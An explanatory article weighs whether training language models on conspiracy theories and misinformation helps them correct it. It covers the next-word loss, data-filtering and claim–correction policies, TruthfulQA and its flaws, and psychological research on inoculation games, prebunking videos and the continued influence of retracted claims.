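# Should AI models be trained on conspiracy theories and misinformation to get better at correcting them?

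## What does it mean for a model to learn from misinformation?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of human writing, much of it from the web. The web contains a good deal of misinformation, which is false or misleading claims presented as fact, whether or not anyone means to deceive. Some misinformation consists of conspiracy theories, which are claims that people secretly coordinated to bring something about. Most of the conspiracy theories that researchers study are false, though some have proved true.

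Developers choose a model's training data, so they have to decide what to do with the false claims in it. They can remove these claims to stop the model from repeating them, or keep them, perhaps in an altered form, on the theory that a model never trained on false claims will be poor at answering them.

### Training stages and the next-word loss

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. It starts with a network whose internal numbers, called parameters, are arbitrary, and adjusts them until the network predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) as well as it can. The technical report *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature, and then, with the same objective, on about 1.9 trillion more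 tokens of carefully selected text.

Anyone who has a finished model can keep training it in the same way on new documents, which is called continued pretraining. Fine-tuning comes later and uses a smaller set of chosen examples, often questions with the desired answers, and developers usually score the model only on the answer. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Researchers refer to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together as post-training, and call a model that has not yet been through them a base model. A user can also supply text in context, meaning in the prompt. This changes none of the model's parameters, and its effect ends with the conversation.

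The format of the training text seems to matter as well as its content. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic tried to teach their model the contents of a long document about its intended character. They trained some copies on ordinary documents and others on the same material rewritten as chat, and the copies trained on documents did better on tests of factual recall. Their explanation is that a model gets most of its knowledge from documents and learns from chat mainly how to use it. If they are right, a false claim on a web page may affect a model rather differently from the same claim in a fine-tuning answer.

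Pretraining works by minimising a quantity called the loss. For a document made of the tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$, it is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Take the false sentence "The Moon landings were fake." Suppose that, after the first four words, the model gives "fake" a probability of 0.02. The loss on that word is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. Training shifts the parameters so that "fake" becomes likelier in that position, and at a probability of 0.5 the loss has fallen to about 0.7. Nothing in the formula depends on whether anyone landed on the Moon. Had the sentence ended in "real", the arithmetic would have been the same.

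Now suppose that 30% of the documents containing those four words continue with "fake" and 70% with "real". If the model gives "fake" the probability $p$ and "real" the rest, its average loss is −0.3 ln $p$ − 0.7 ln(1 − $p$), which is smallest at exactly $p$ = 0.3. The best possible predictor therefore produces the false ending three times in ten. It also uses everything earlier in the document, so "fake" will be likely after a page of hoax forum posts and unlikely after an encyclopedia heading. A base model has learned to continue both kinds of text. Saying that a model "believes" a claim is shorthand for saying that it tends to assert the claim, or choose it over its rival, across many kinds of question, and implies nothing about whether the model has experiences.

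A model may favor true statements over false ones because true statements fit together, but this advantage can disappear when the false ones fit together too. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this on small models and mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that only copied frequencies would put half of its probability on the correct version. When the errors were random, the correct version received 59% at the largest of the four main sizes, 86 million parameters. When all the errors followed one consistent false rule, it received between 43.5% and 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below half to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. Models did favor the truth over one false rule that was constructed differently, for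 reasons that remain unclear. Frequency also had a large effect. When consistent wrong solutions outnumbered right ones by four to one, the model preferred the wrong one in 90% of pairs. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, and an arithmetic rule is much simpler than a conspiracy theory. Still, a theory that believers have developed over decades looks more like a consistent false rule than like random errors.

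Few people use a base model, so the training loss does not fully determine what users see. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that large corpora contain many factual errors, which base models may replicate, and that post-training then reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. An experiment on a base model may find much more harm from false text, or much less, than one on the finished product.

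### Four policies for false text

The table shows what a model would train on under each of the four main policies, using the Moon-landing claim.

| Policy | Example training document |
|---|---|
| Filter false text out | "Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969. Armstrong and Aldrin spent about two and a half hours outside." (The hoax page is gone.) |
| Leave it in, unlabelled | "The Moon landings were fake. Look at the flag. It waves, and there is no wind on the Moon." |
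| Attach a warning label | "Warning: the following text is false. The Moon landings were fake. Look at the flag. It waves, and there is no wind on the Moon." |
| Train on claim–correction pairs | "Claim: the Moon landings were fake, because the flag waves. Correction: this is false. A rod held the flag out, and it swung when the astronauts twisted the pole." |

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that filtering abusive text out of training data is already routine. Falsehoods are harder to filter because a false sentence can look like a true one. A filter that removes every page mentioning a Moon hoax will also remove the pages that debunk it.

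When a false passage carries a warning label, the loss still covers every word of it, but the model learns to predict those words in the context of the warning. The label is meant to make "fake" likely after a warning while keeping it unlikely elsewhere. Similarly, in earlier toxicity research that Li and colleagues build on, experimenters labeled each sentence of the training text with how toxic it was.

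Pairing a false claim with its correction works differently in fine-tuning and in continued pretraining. In fine-tuning, the claim can go in the question and the correction in the answer, so that the model is trained to produce only the correction. In continued pretraining, the loss is normally computed on the whole text, so the model is trained to predict the claim as well. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) propose the fine-tuning version, which they call "model immunization", in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*. Producing such text in bulk is no longer a serious obstacle, since the K2-Horizon developers generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic pretraining text.

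### Recognising, not repeating, and correcting

People who argue about these policies often speak of models getting "better" at handling misinformation, but the word covers several abilities, and a model can have one without the others. It may recognise a false claim when asked to judge one, avoid repeating the claim in its own writing, or correct the claim in a way that changes a person's mind.

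A model's ability to recognize misinformation is only loosely related to its tendency to repeat it. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a base model produces errors at a rate at least roughly twice the rate at which it misjudges whether a given text is valid, where the judgments are based on the model's own probabilities. Their proof assumes that the training text is error-free and that the judging test is half valid statements and half random errors. A model that recognizes errors poorly must therefore produce some, but one that recognizes them well may still produce them. When Li and colleagues added text from 4chan, an unruly anonymous forum, to a model's pretraining data, the model became better at detecting toxic language, but its own unprompted output also became more toxic. Raza and colleagues give an example closer to misinformation, in which a model can answer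 correctly that the Earth is round and then write flat-Earth material on request.

To correct a false claim, a model has to address the reasons a particular person finds it convincing, and even an accurate reply may not change that person's mind. Only an experiment that measures people's beliefs before and after a correction can show whether it worked. Most experiments on training data score only the model's text.

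### TruthfulQA and its decline

Much of the early evidence that models pick up human misconceptions comes from one test, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). It has 817 questions, on subjects from health and law to conspiracies, that some people answer falsely. The questions target "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that a model gives because its training text makes them likely. When asked who really caused 9/11, GPT-3, a large OpenAI model of the time, answered that the US government did. Lin and colleagues tried draft questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They wrote the other 380 without this check.

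The best result came from GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. It was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. An answer counted as truthful if it avoided asserting anything false, so even "No comment" passed. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

The effect of model size attracted the most attention. Larger models generally did worse, and in one family the largest was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while a smaller version answered that the mirror would shatter. This may be because larger models reach a lower training loss, which means they fit their training text more closely, including its superstitions. Lin and colleagues also considered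 whether the odd wording of the questions was causing the errors. They changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on these controls.

That trend has since disappeared. In a 2025 post, *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, the team reported that even base models now seemed to improve with size, and that the strongest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human level on a new two-choice version. Base models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, which the team took as a sign that much of the chat models' truthfulness comes from post-training.

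Shortcuts can also produce high scores on TruthfulQA. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reported that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions, a finding that prompted the two-choice version. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) then reported that six surface features, such as length, hedging and above all the number of negations, were enough to pick the right answer in the new version 68.9% of the time, again without the questions. It also cites an experiment in which a small language model that saw only the answer choices reached 83%. The paper acknowledges that "no" is often the correct reply to a question about a misconception. But this makes the test especially hard to use for judging claim–correction training, because a model trained on thousands of corrections, most of them denials,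 could gain points simply by favouring negative answers.

Contamination is another problem. *BenchMarker* (2026), an audit of twelve multiple-choice tests, found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online, where later pretraining runs may include them, and found that contaminated items tended to inflate scores. A gain on TruthfulQA is now weak evidence unless other tests show similar gains.

### The case for exposure and the case against

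Supporters of training models on misinformation start from the idea that nobody can rebut a claim they have never encountered. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey of why models produce false statements, argues that models trained without varied misleading examples can fail to recognise and correct common misconceptions. Raza and colleagues add that filtering removes particular claims without teaching models the skill of rejecting falsehoods. In their view, misinformation also takes recurring forms, such as the vague appeal to "some experts", the invented citation, or the question with a false premise, and deleting any list of false statements leaves these forms in place. They draw on prebunking, which gives people a weakened falsehood and its rebuttal before they encounter the full-strength version.

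The slogan is too strong if taken literally, because a model may be able to correct a claim it never saw in training. A user who asks about the waving flag in Moon landing footage puts the claim in the prompt, and a model that knows enough physics might work out a reply. Exposure to misinformation could more plausibly teach a model which claims are circulating and what evidence believers cite for them. That would help most with theories that have accumulated many such claims. Debunking articles describe these claims and also answer them, so the case for keeping those articles in the training data is at least as strong as the case for keeping the raw material.

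The argument against exposure is that the training loss makes a model more likely to produce a false sentence in similar contexts each time it trains on an unlabelled copy. The 2021 TruthfulQA results show models repeating popular myths, and Krestnikov's small models had no general tendency to discard consistent errors. Supporters can reply that post-training will suppress the repetition and leave the knowledge in place. Much of the dispute depends on whether that reply is right, and on whether a label or a correction can let a model learn what a claim says without becoming more likely to assert it.

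### What a fair test needs

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 2,000 claim–correction pairs and finds that it rejects more false claims than before. The false claims may not be the cause, since any fine-tuning on careful, factual answers might make a model more careful. To isolate their effect, the developer needs a matched truthful control, which is a second copy of the model given the same amount and form of training, but with true statements in place of the false ones. Only the difference between the two copies can be attributed to the falsehoods. Raza and colleagues' zero-dose comparison uses the original model with no fine-tuning, so it can't separate the effect of the false claims from the effect of fine-tuning in general.

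The test claims must also be absent from training, because a model can memorise 2,000 rejections. How much they should differ from the training claims depends on what the developer hopes to show. A reworded training claim is an easy test, a new claim on the same subject is harder, and a claim on another subject is harder still. A rumour that first appeared after training ended is closest to what a deployed model will face.

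A model can also raise false alarms by rejecting true claims. Suppose users submit 2,000 claims, of which 100 are false. One model rejects 80 of the false claims and 5% of the true ones, for 95 false alarms. Another rejects 95 of the false claims and 40% of the true ones, for 760 false alarms. The second model would score higher on a test made up entirely of false claims, but it would be close to worthless in use. A test therefore needs true claims as well, including some that sound like conspiracy theories. For example, US health officials withheld syphilis treatment from Black men in Tuskegee for decades while misleading them about their care. A model that has learned only to reject claims of official cover-ups will reject this one.

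## Does practice against weakened misinformation protect people?

Supporters of training models on misinformation take the idea of a protective dose from inoculation theory, which the American psychologist William McGuire developed in the early 1960s. McGuire studied beliefs that people had never heard anyone dispute. In a 1961 experiment, he and Demetrios Papageorgis used health advice that almost everyone accepted, such as brushing one's teeth after every meal. Some participants read arguments for the advice, while others read a few arguments against it with refutations. All later read a stronger attack. Those who had read the refuted counterarguments kept their belief better than those who had read only supporting arguments. McGuire compared this to vaccination, in which a weakened virus prepares the body for the real one.

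A modern prebunk warns people that somebody may try to mislead them and gives them a weakened example of misinformation with a rebuttal. In theory, the warning motivates people to defend themselves, and the example and rebuttal teach them how.

Some prebunks address a single claim. A message might warn readers about a petition suggesting that scientists disagree over human-caused global warming, and explain why the petition is misleading. Others teach a technique, such as presenting two options as though there were no others, in the hope that people will recognise it on any subject. A technique-based prebunk can be ready before a rumour exists, and its designers don't have to settle every disputed fact, but it may be weaker. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier meta-analysis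 in which inoculation against specific content had larger effects than inoculation against techniques.

McGuire's participants already held the belief he wanted to protect. Many people who see a prebunk today have seen the false claim before, and some accept it, so prebunking is less distinct from debunking in practice than in the theory.

### The game and the videos

The best-known technique-based intervention is *Bad News*, a free browser game that people have played more than a million times. Players run a fake-news operation and try to gain followers without losing all credibility. Over about 15 minutes, they learn six techniques: impersonating people, using emotional language, polarising groups, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling.

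In *Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation*, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019) invited players of the game to rate the reliability of the same five news items before and after playing, and about 14,000 did. Ratings of the three false items fell by a Cohen's *d* of at least 0.30, while ratings of the two true items changed by 0.04 or less. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. At 0.5, a random member of the higher-scoring group would score higher than a random member of the other group about 64% of the time.

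That trial had no control group. Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020), in *Good News about Bad News*, included one by assigning about 200 people to play either Bad News or Tetris. Belief in false tweets fell more among the Bad News players (*d* = 0.60). Participants also rated three true tweets, but the paper does not include those ratings.

A 90-second video reaches more people than a 15-minute game. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five such videos with Google's Jigsaw unit, on emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks. The videos use harmless, comic examples, including one from the cartoon *Family Guy*. Their paper, *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), reports six randomised trials in which 6,464 Americans watched either one of these videos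 or a video about freezer burn. They then rated ten invented social media posts, each shown at random in a manipulative or a neutral version.

In the first five trials, the effect on recognising the technique ranged from 0.28 for scapegoating to 0.68 for false dichotomies. It was smaller for judging which posts were trustworthy (0.10 to 0.32), and smaller still for choosing which posts to share (0.10 to 0.22). A repeat of the emotional-language trial a year later produced somewhat larger effects on all three measures.

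The team then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where nearly a million people watched at least 30 seconds. Within a day, some viewers saw a single headline and had to say which technique it used, if any. One headline said that caffeine either keeps you awake for four hours or has no effect at all. Roozenbeek and colleagues found that recognition was about 5% higher among 11,432 viewers than among 11,200 similar users who had not seen a video. The effect was 0.09 on a related scale for proportions, just below the 0.10 they had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. Each view cost five cents, so even a small benefit might be worth the money.

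However, every headline in the YouTube test contained one of the two techniques. If a video about false dichotomies made viewers more likely to see them everywhere, they would have scored well without getting any better at telling them from ordinary sentences.

### How quickly the effect fades

Maertens and colleagues followed people for about a month in five experiments with 11,759 participants. They tested a text about the scientific consensus on climate change, the Bad News game, and the video on emotional language. Some participants also received a booster after eight or nine days. The table gives the difference from the control group as Cohen's *d*.

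| Format | Immediately | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text on one claim | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Bad News game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video on one technique | 0.30 | Not measured in this trial | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the booster |

The game had the largest immediate effect but lost most of it in little over a week. The text's effect faded more slowly, perhaps because the later test covered the same claim people had read about. The evidence on videos is mixed. In the largest video trial, about four-fifths of the effect remained after a month, but Maertens and colleagues also write in their discussion that the video effects lost significance within two weeks.

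Boosters had mixed results too. A second reading of the climate text clearly improved people's memory of it, but the gain in resistance to the misinformation over a single reading was not statistically significant. A second game improved memory but did not restore a detectable effect on judgement. The most successful booster was a short video that explained again how to spot emotional manipulation. A video that only reminded people of the threat did no better than a repeat of the original. Across the experiments, how much people remembered predicted their resistance better than how motivated they felt. Prebunking therefore seems to depend heavily on ordinary learning and forgetting, and Maertens and colleagues caution against expecting as much protection as a medical vaccine gives.

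### Better judgement or more suspicion?

A person can reject more false headlines by becoming better at telling true from false, or by becoming more suspicious of all headlines. Signal detection theory, which grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War, separates these two changes. Let the hit rate *H* be the share of false headlines that someone rejects, and the false-alarm rate *F* the share of true headlines that they reject. Discrimination, the ability to tell the two kinds apart, is

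$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Thus $z(0.5)$ is 0, $z(0.84)$ is about 1 and $z(0.16)$ is about −1. A person who rejects true and false headlines equally often has a $d'$ of zero. (This $d'$ is a different quantity from Cohen's *d*.) Response bias, the general readiness to reject, has its own formula:

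$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

With hits defined as above, a negative $c$ means that the person leans towards rejecting. Suppose a reader judges 100 false and 100 true headlines:

| Reader | False headlines rejected | True headlines rejected | Gap | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 69 | 31 | 38 | 0.99 | 0 |
| More suspicious | 84 | 50 | 34 | 0.99 | −0.50 |
| Better at telling them apart | 77 | 23 | 54 | 1.48 | 0 |
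| More trusting | 31 | 7 | 24 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The suspicious reader in the second row catches 15 more false headlines than the reader in the first, but also rejects half of the true ones, and $d'$ is unchanged. An experimenter who counted only the false headlines caught would still report a success. Only the reader in the third row shows improved judgement, despite catching fewer false headlines than the suspicious reader.

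Subtracting one rejection rate from the other doesn't solve the problem. The gap widens from 24 to 38 when a reader moves from the last row to the first, even though the reader has only become less trusting. The video trials measured "discernment" as a difference between average ratings, and *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) argues that such differences still mix discrimination with bias.

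*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) applied this kind of analysis to five published papers on Bad News and a similar game about COVID-19, *Go Viral!*. Participants had rated items on seven-point scales, so the analysis used the area under the curve, a relative of $d'$. This is roughly the chance that a random true item gets a higher rating than a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the original Bad News data, it rose only from 0.88 to 0.91. Even that gain was doubtful, because the true items were widely reported events that players already rated close to the top of the scale.

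Across all the experiments, discrimination improved by a *d* of 0.17 among people who played the games and 0.09 among people who played Tetris or nothing, a difference that was not statistically significant. Bias towards calling items false increased by 0.57 and 0.16 respectively, a significant difference. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that the games mainly make people more cautious. Their evidence for the added caution is stronger than their evidence that discrimination stayed the same, because the published statistics imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4 for the games' extra effect on discrimination. That interval includes both a useful benefit and no benefit.

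New data gave a similar result. Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, repeated the Tetris comparison in four student-run experiments with 353 Canadian undergraduates, using eight true tweets instead of three. After Bad News, belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 and belief in true tweets fell by 0.51. Players' ability to tell true tweets from false ones did not change, and a Bayesian test favoured no effect over an effect by about eight to one.

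The concern about general suspicion applies to more than inoculation. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) studied fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation in experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. These measures reduced false beliefs but also increased scepticism, including towards accurate information. People are already sceptical of true news, as Pfänder and Altay (2025) found in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis of how people judge headlines. Seabrooke and colleagues point out that most people see far more true news than false, which makes it harmful to mistake true news for false.

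The inoculation researchers replied with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos made people better at telling reliable information from unreliable information, without making them more sceptical of everything. This answers the original criticism directly and also covers videos, which Modirrousta-Galian and Higham had not examined.

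The psychologist Tom Stafford considers the new analysis rigorous but notes, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, that all 33 experiments came from the inoculation researchers' own extended group. If the group's false items tend to have unrealistically clear signs of being false, people could learn those signs without getting much better at judging what they read every day, and more experiments of the same kind would not reveal the problem. Stafford also counts the work of Hoes and colleagues as an independent test that contradicts the group's findings, but the measures they found to increase scepticism were familiar ones other than inoculation.

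A trial of the game Bad News with 1,002 Indian participants found an unusually large gain in discrimination, 0.45. But everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the second set may have been easier. In December 2025, Seabrooke and colleagues published an independent test that gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants and varied which set came first. Discrimination, measured by the area under the curve, was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it, and overall bias did not change significantly either. The weaknesses of their trial included having no control group and only two true headlines in each test. They had recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.3, so they could easily have missed a smaller one.

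Feedback may improve the game. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) added exercises in which players judged items and learned whether their judgments were right. In the largest of their experiments that Seabrooke and colleagues summarise, with 2,558 people, the game alone made players more suspicious (0.35) and did not improve discrimination. With the exercises, suspicion rose about half as much and discrimination improved, though only by 0.06. In a smaller experiment, discrimination improved by 0.19.

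These results give little reason to expect Bad News by itself to make people much better at telling true news from false. The case for the videos is stronger because their trials used closely matched manipulative and neutral posts, and a signal-detection analysis has since supported them. But recognising a manipulative technique is different from recognising a falsehood. Roozenbeek and colleagues acknowledge that their manipulative posts were not always false, and respectable newspapers also publish emotional and polarising stories. Bad News teaches players to treat conspiracy theories as a warning sign, which would also make them suspicious of an accurate account of the Tuskegee study.

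### What the protection depends on

These interventions use deliberately weakened misinformation. The videos avoid politics and use invented examples, and Bad News exaggerates its fake posts so that players can see what is wrong with them. But none of the trials described above compared a weak example with a strong one, so they can't show how much the weakening matters.

There is better evidence about the rebuttal, because some experiments included people who saw misinformation without one. In the climate experiment by Maertens and colleagues, participants estimated what percentage of scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. The average estimate fell from 84% to 80% among those who read the misleading petition with no preparation, but rose from 85% to 92% among those who read the inoculation message first. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation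 through inoculation*, likewise found that articles giving false balance to climate sceptics lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement, though the result was only just significant and their other measures showed no clear effect. In these comparisons, exposure alone, if anything, moved people slightly towards the false claim rather than protecting them. A later correction may not fully undo this shift, a problem psychologists call the continued-influence effect.

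People in these trials also knew they were taking part in an exercise about deception. Bad News players know the posts they write are fake, and the videos begin with a warning. Researchers then usually ask participants directly whether a post is manipulative or reliable, which reminds them to use what they learned.

Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) removed that reminder in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*. In four randomised experiments, 3,832 participants scrolled through a simulated feed as they would at home and, partway through, watched either the emotional-language video or a control video. The emotional-language video reduced sharing of emotionally manipulative posts only when the feed consisted entirely of invented posts from the emotional-language trials, and then only by 0.16. It had no reliable effect on sharing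 when the feed contained real tweets or invented posts that used other techniques. The same video had performed well when experimenters asked people to look for manipulation.

An earlier British trial was more encouraging. In *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023) showed 2,430 people real misinformation posts on a simulated platform, and inoculation reduced engagement with those posts more than "false" tags did. Wang and colleagues measured something different, counting engagement with emotional posts whether or not they were false. Even so, people evidently do not always apply the lesson unless prompted.

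Language models can get some of these ingredients in training. A label can provide the warning, and claim–correction pairs can provide the rebuttal, as in "model immunization". Raw web text often has neither, and nobody has weakened the misinformation in it. Players of the game Bad News spend about 15 minutes producing misinformation and earning followers for it, yet they trust such posts less afterwards, presumably because they understand that they are playing a part. When a model trains on the same posts as ordinary text, however, the loss only rewards it for predicting them.

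## Do corrections work in people, and do they ever backfire?

Psychologists have worried that debunking, which corrects a false claim people have already encountered, could fail in two ways. People may keep reasoning from the claim after accepting that it is false (the continued-influence effect), or the correction may leave them believing it more than before (the backfire effect). Experiments have repeatedly found continued influence, though estimates of its size vary widely, while most attempts to reproduce backfire have failed. Both effects are relevant to training models on claim–correction pairs, because each pair has to repeat the false claim to answer it.

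### The warehouse fire

Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, psychologists at the University of Michigan, published the standard demonstration of continued influence in 1994, using a story adapted from a 1988 experiment. *Memory and Discredited Information* (Johnson and Seifert, 1992) reports an earlier version, in which 64 students read a booklet of 13 short messages about a fire at a stationery warehouse. They learned early on that a short circuit in a closet had probably started the fire. In the fifth message, a police investigator passed on reports that the closet had contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. Other messages described thick, oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes.

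The investigator then withdrew the claim, because the closet had been empty. Some students read this retraction right after the claim, and others near the end of the booklet. A control group read from the start that the closet was empty.

After a recall test and ten minutes of unrelated work, the students answered ten questions about facts in the story and ten that required inferences. One inference question was "What could have caused the explosions?" and another asked why an insurer might refuse to pay. Students who had read the late retraction gave an average of 3.5 answers consistent with carelessly stored paint and gas. Those who had read the immediate retraction gave 4.0, and the control group gave 1.3. Yet everyone in the late group and 91% of the immediate group had recalled the correction. Some of these answers would have occurred anyway, as they did in the control group, because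 the scoring also counted general remarks about carelessness. Subtracting the control group's average leaves two or three answers in ten attributable to the retracted claim.

The effect is probably smaller than the early experiments suggested. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking*, gave a French translation of the story to 44 people, who divided ten points among four possible answers to each of six questions. Those who had read the claim and its retraction gave 21.7 of the 60 points to answers based on the claim, while those who had never read it gave 15.8, close to the 15 expected from an even split. The difference was a Cohen's *d* of 0.69, compared with 1.52 in the 1994 experiment. With so few participants, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.3.

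### Why the retracted cause survives

One explanation is that people build a mental model of an event's causes and effects, and a bare retraction removes a cause without replacing it. If the closet was empty, nothing obvious in the story explains the explosions, so readers still blame the gas cylinders. Another explanation is that people fail to retrieve the correction. A question about the explosions reminds them of the cylinders, but not of the later message that there weren't any. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* treats the two explanations as complementary.

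*Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993) tested whether readers mention paint and gas merely because they have them in mind. In one version of the story, a shop across the street sold them. Four-fifths of these readers remembered what the shop sold, but they averaged only 1.1 answers involving paint, gas or carelessness. Readers who were told that the materials were in the closet, and then that they were not, averaged 3.4. People seem to keep using a retracted claim mainly when it explains something.

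This suggests that a correction should supply another cause. In a second experiment with 81 students, some readers of the retraction also learned that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and empty drums, which pointed to arson. The table gives averages per student.

| What the students read | Answers fitting paint and gas | Answers fitting arson | Direct mentions of paint or gas |
|---|---|---|---|
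| Paint and gas in the closet, no retraction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| The same, then "the closet was empty" | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| The same, then "the closet was empty" and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Empty closet from the start, and signs of arson | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The retraction alone made almost no difference. Readers who could blame an arsonist instead drew nearly as few conclusions from the paint and gas as people who had never heard of them. But they still mentioned the paint and gas about as often as readers who got no correction.

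Later evidence for this remedy is less clear. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, ran the experiment online with 78 Americans. A bare retraction clearly reduced references to the paint and gas, but it was unclear from their data whether adding arson helped further. Participants had to spend at least ten seconds on each message, which may have made them pay more attention to the retraction.

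Some readers may also have doubted the retraction, since oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes are what one would expect from burning paint and gas cylinders. Part of what psychologists count as continued influence may therefore be reasonable doubt about the retraction.

The retrieval explanation has support too. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, a study of eye movements, readers who were explicitly reminded of a retracted claim relied on it less and remembered the retraction better. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) found that a detailed warning about the continued-influence effect reduced people's reliance on retracted claims more than a general warning that the media do not always check their facts. More recent attempts to separate the explanations have had mixed results. *The continued influence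 effect and situation models* favours the mental model explanation, while the results of *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* are closer to failed retrieval.

Continued influence does not always occur. According to *Did he or didn't he?*, experiments on whether a withdrawn accusation still affects people's impression of the accused have had mixed results. One possible reason is that these experiments often present a list of unconnected facts about a person, so the accusation doesn't explain any of the other facts.

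### How much corrections help

Researchers measure a correction's success in two ways. They can compare people who read a false claim and its correction with people who read only the claim, which shows how much the correction helped. Or they can compare the corrected group with people who never read the claim, which shows how much of the claim's influence remains.

A prominent meta-analysis combined these measures, which made corrections look less effective than they are. Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín's *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (2023) concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science were, on average, unsuccessful. After some coding errors were corrected, the average effect was *d* = 0.11, which was not significantly different from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues objected in *Corrections are effective for science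 misinformation* (2025) that this figure pooled two different quantities.

Suppose belief in a claim starts at 20 on a 100-point scale, rises to 60 after people read misinformation, and falls to 40 after a correction. The correction has undone half of the misinformation's effect, but counting the 20 points removed as positive and the 20 points remaining as negative gives an average of zero. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compared this to concluding that a diet had no effect because someone who wanted to lose ten pounds lost only five.

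In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), Chan and Albarracín defended the pooled figure as a measure of whether corrections remove a false belief completely. They pointed out that only 28% of the experiments reported both quantities, and that pooling seemed to offset opposite publication biases in the two literatures. These are reasons to use the pooled figure to compare kinds of correction, but they don't mean that an average near zero shows corrections fail. Chan and Albarracín agree that corrections have a positive effect, which they put at 0.39.

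Two broader meta-analyses reported their results as correlations. *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) measured how much corrections help. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) used 32 studies with 6,527 participants to measure how much misinformation still influences people after it is corrected. The table converts the correlations into approximate values of *d*.

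| Quantity | Source | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in belief, all topics | Walter and Murphy | 0.75 |
| Reduction in belief, claims invented for the experiment | Walter and Murphy | 1.09 |
| Reduction in belief, real-world claims | Walter and Murphy | 0.28 |
| Reduction in belief, science claims | Chan and Albarracín | 0.39 |
| Influence remaining, all topics | Walter and Tukachinsky | 0.10 |
| Influence remaining, science claims | Simmons | 0.39 |

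Simmons, who calculated the last figure from Chan and Albarracín's data, warned readers not to cite it because the experiments differ too much for their average to be meaningful. The same caution applies to some degree to every row. The direction of the results is more certain than their size. Corrections reduce false beliefs, but the misinformation usually still has some influence.

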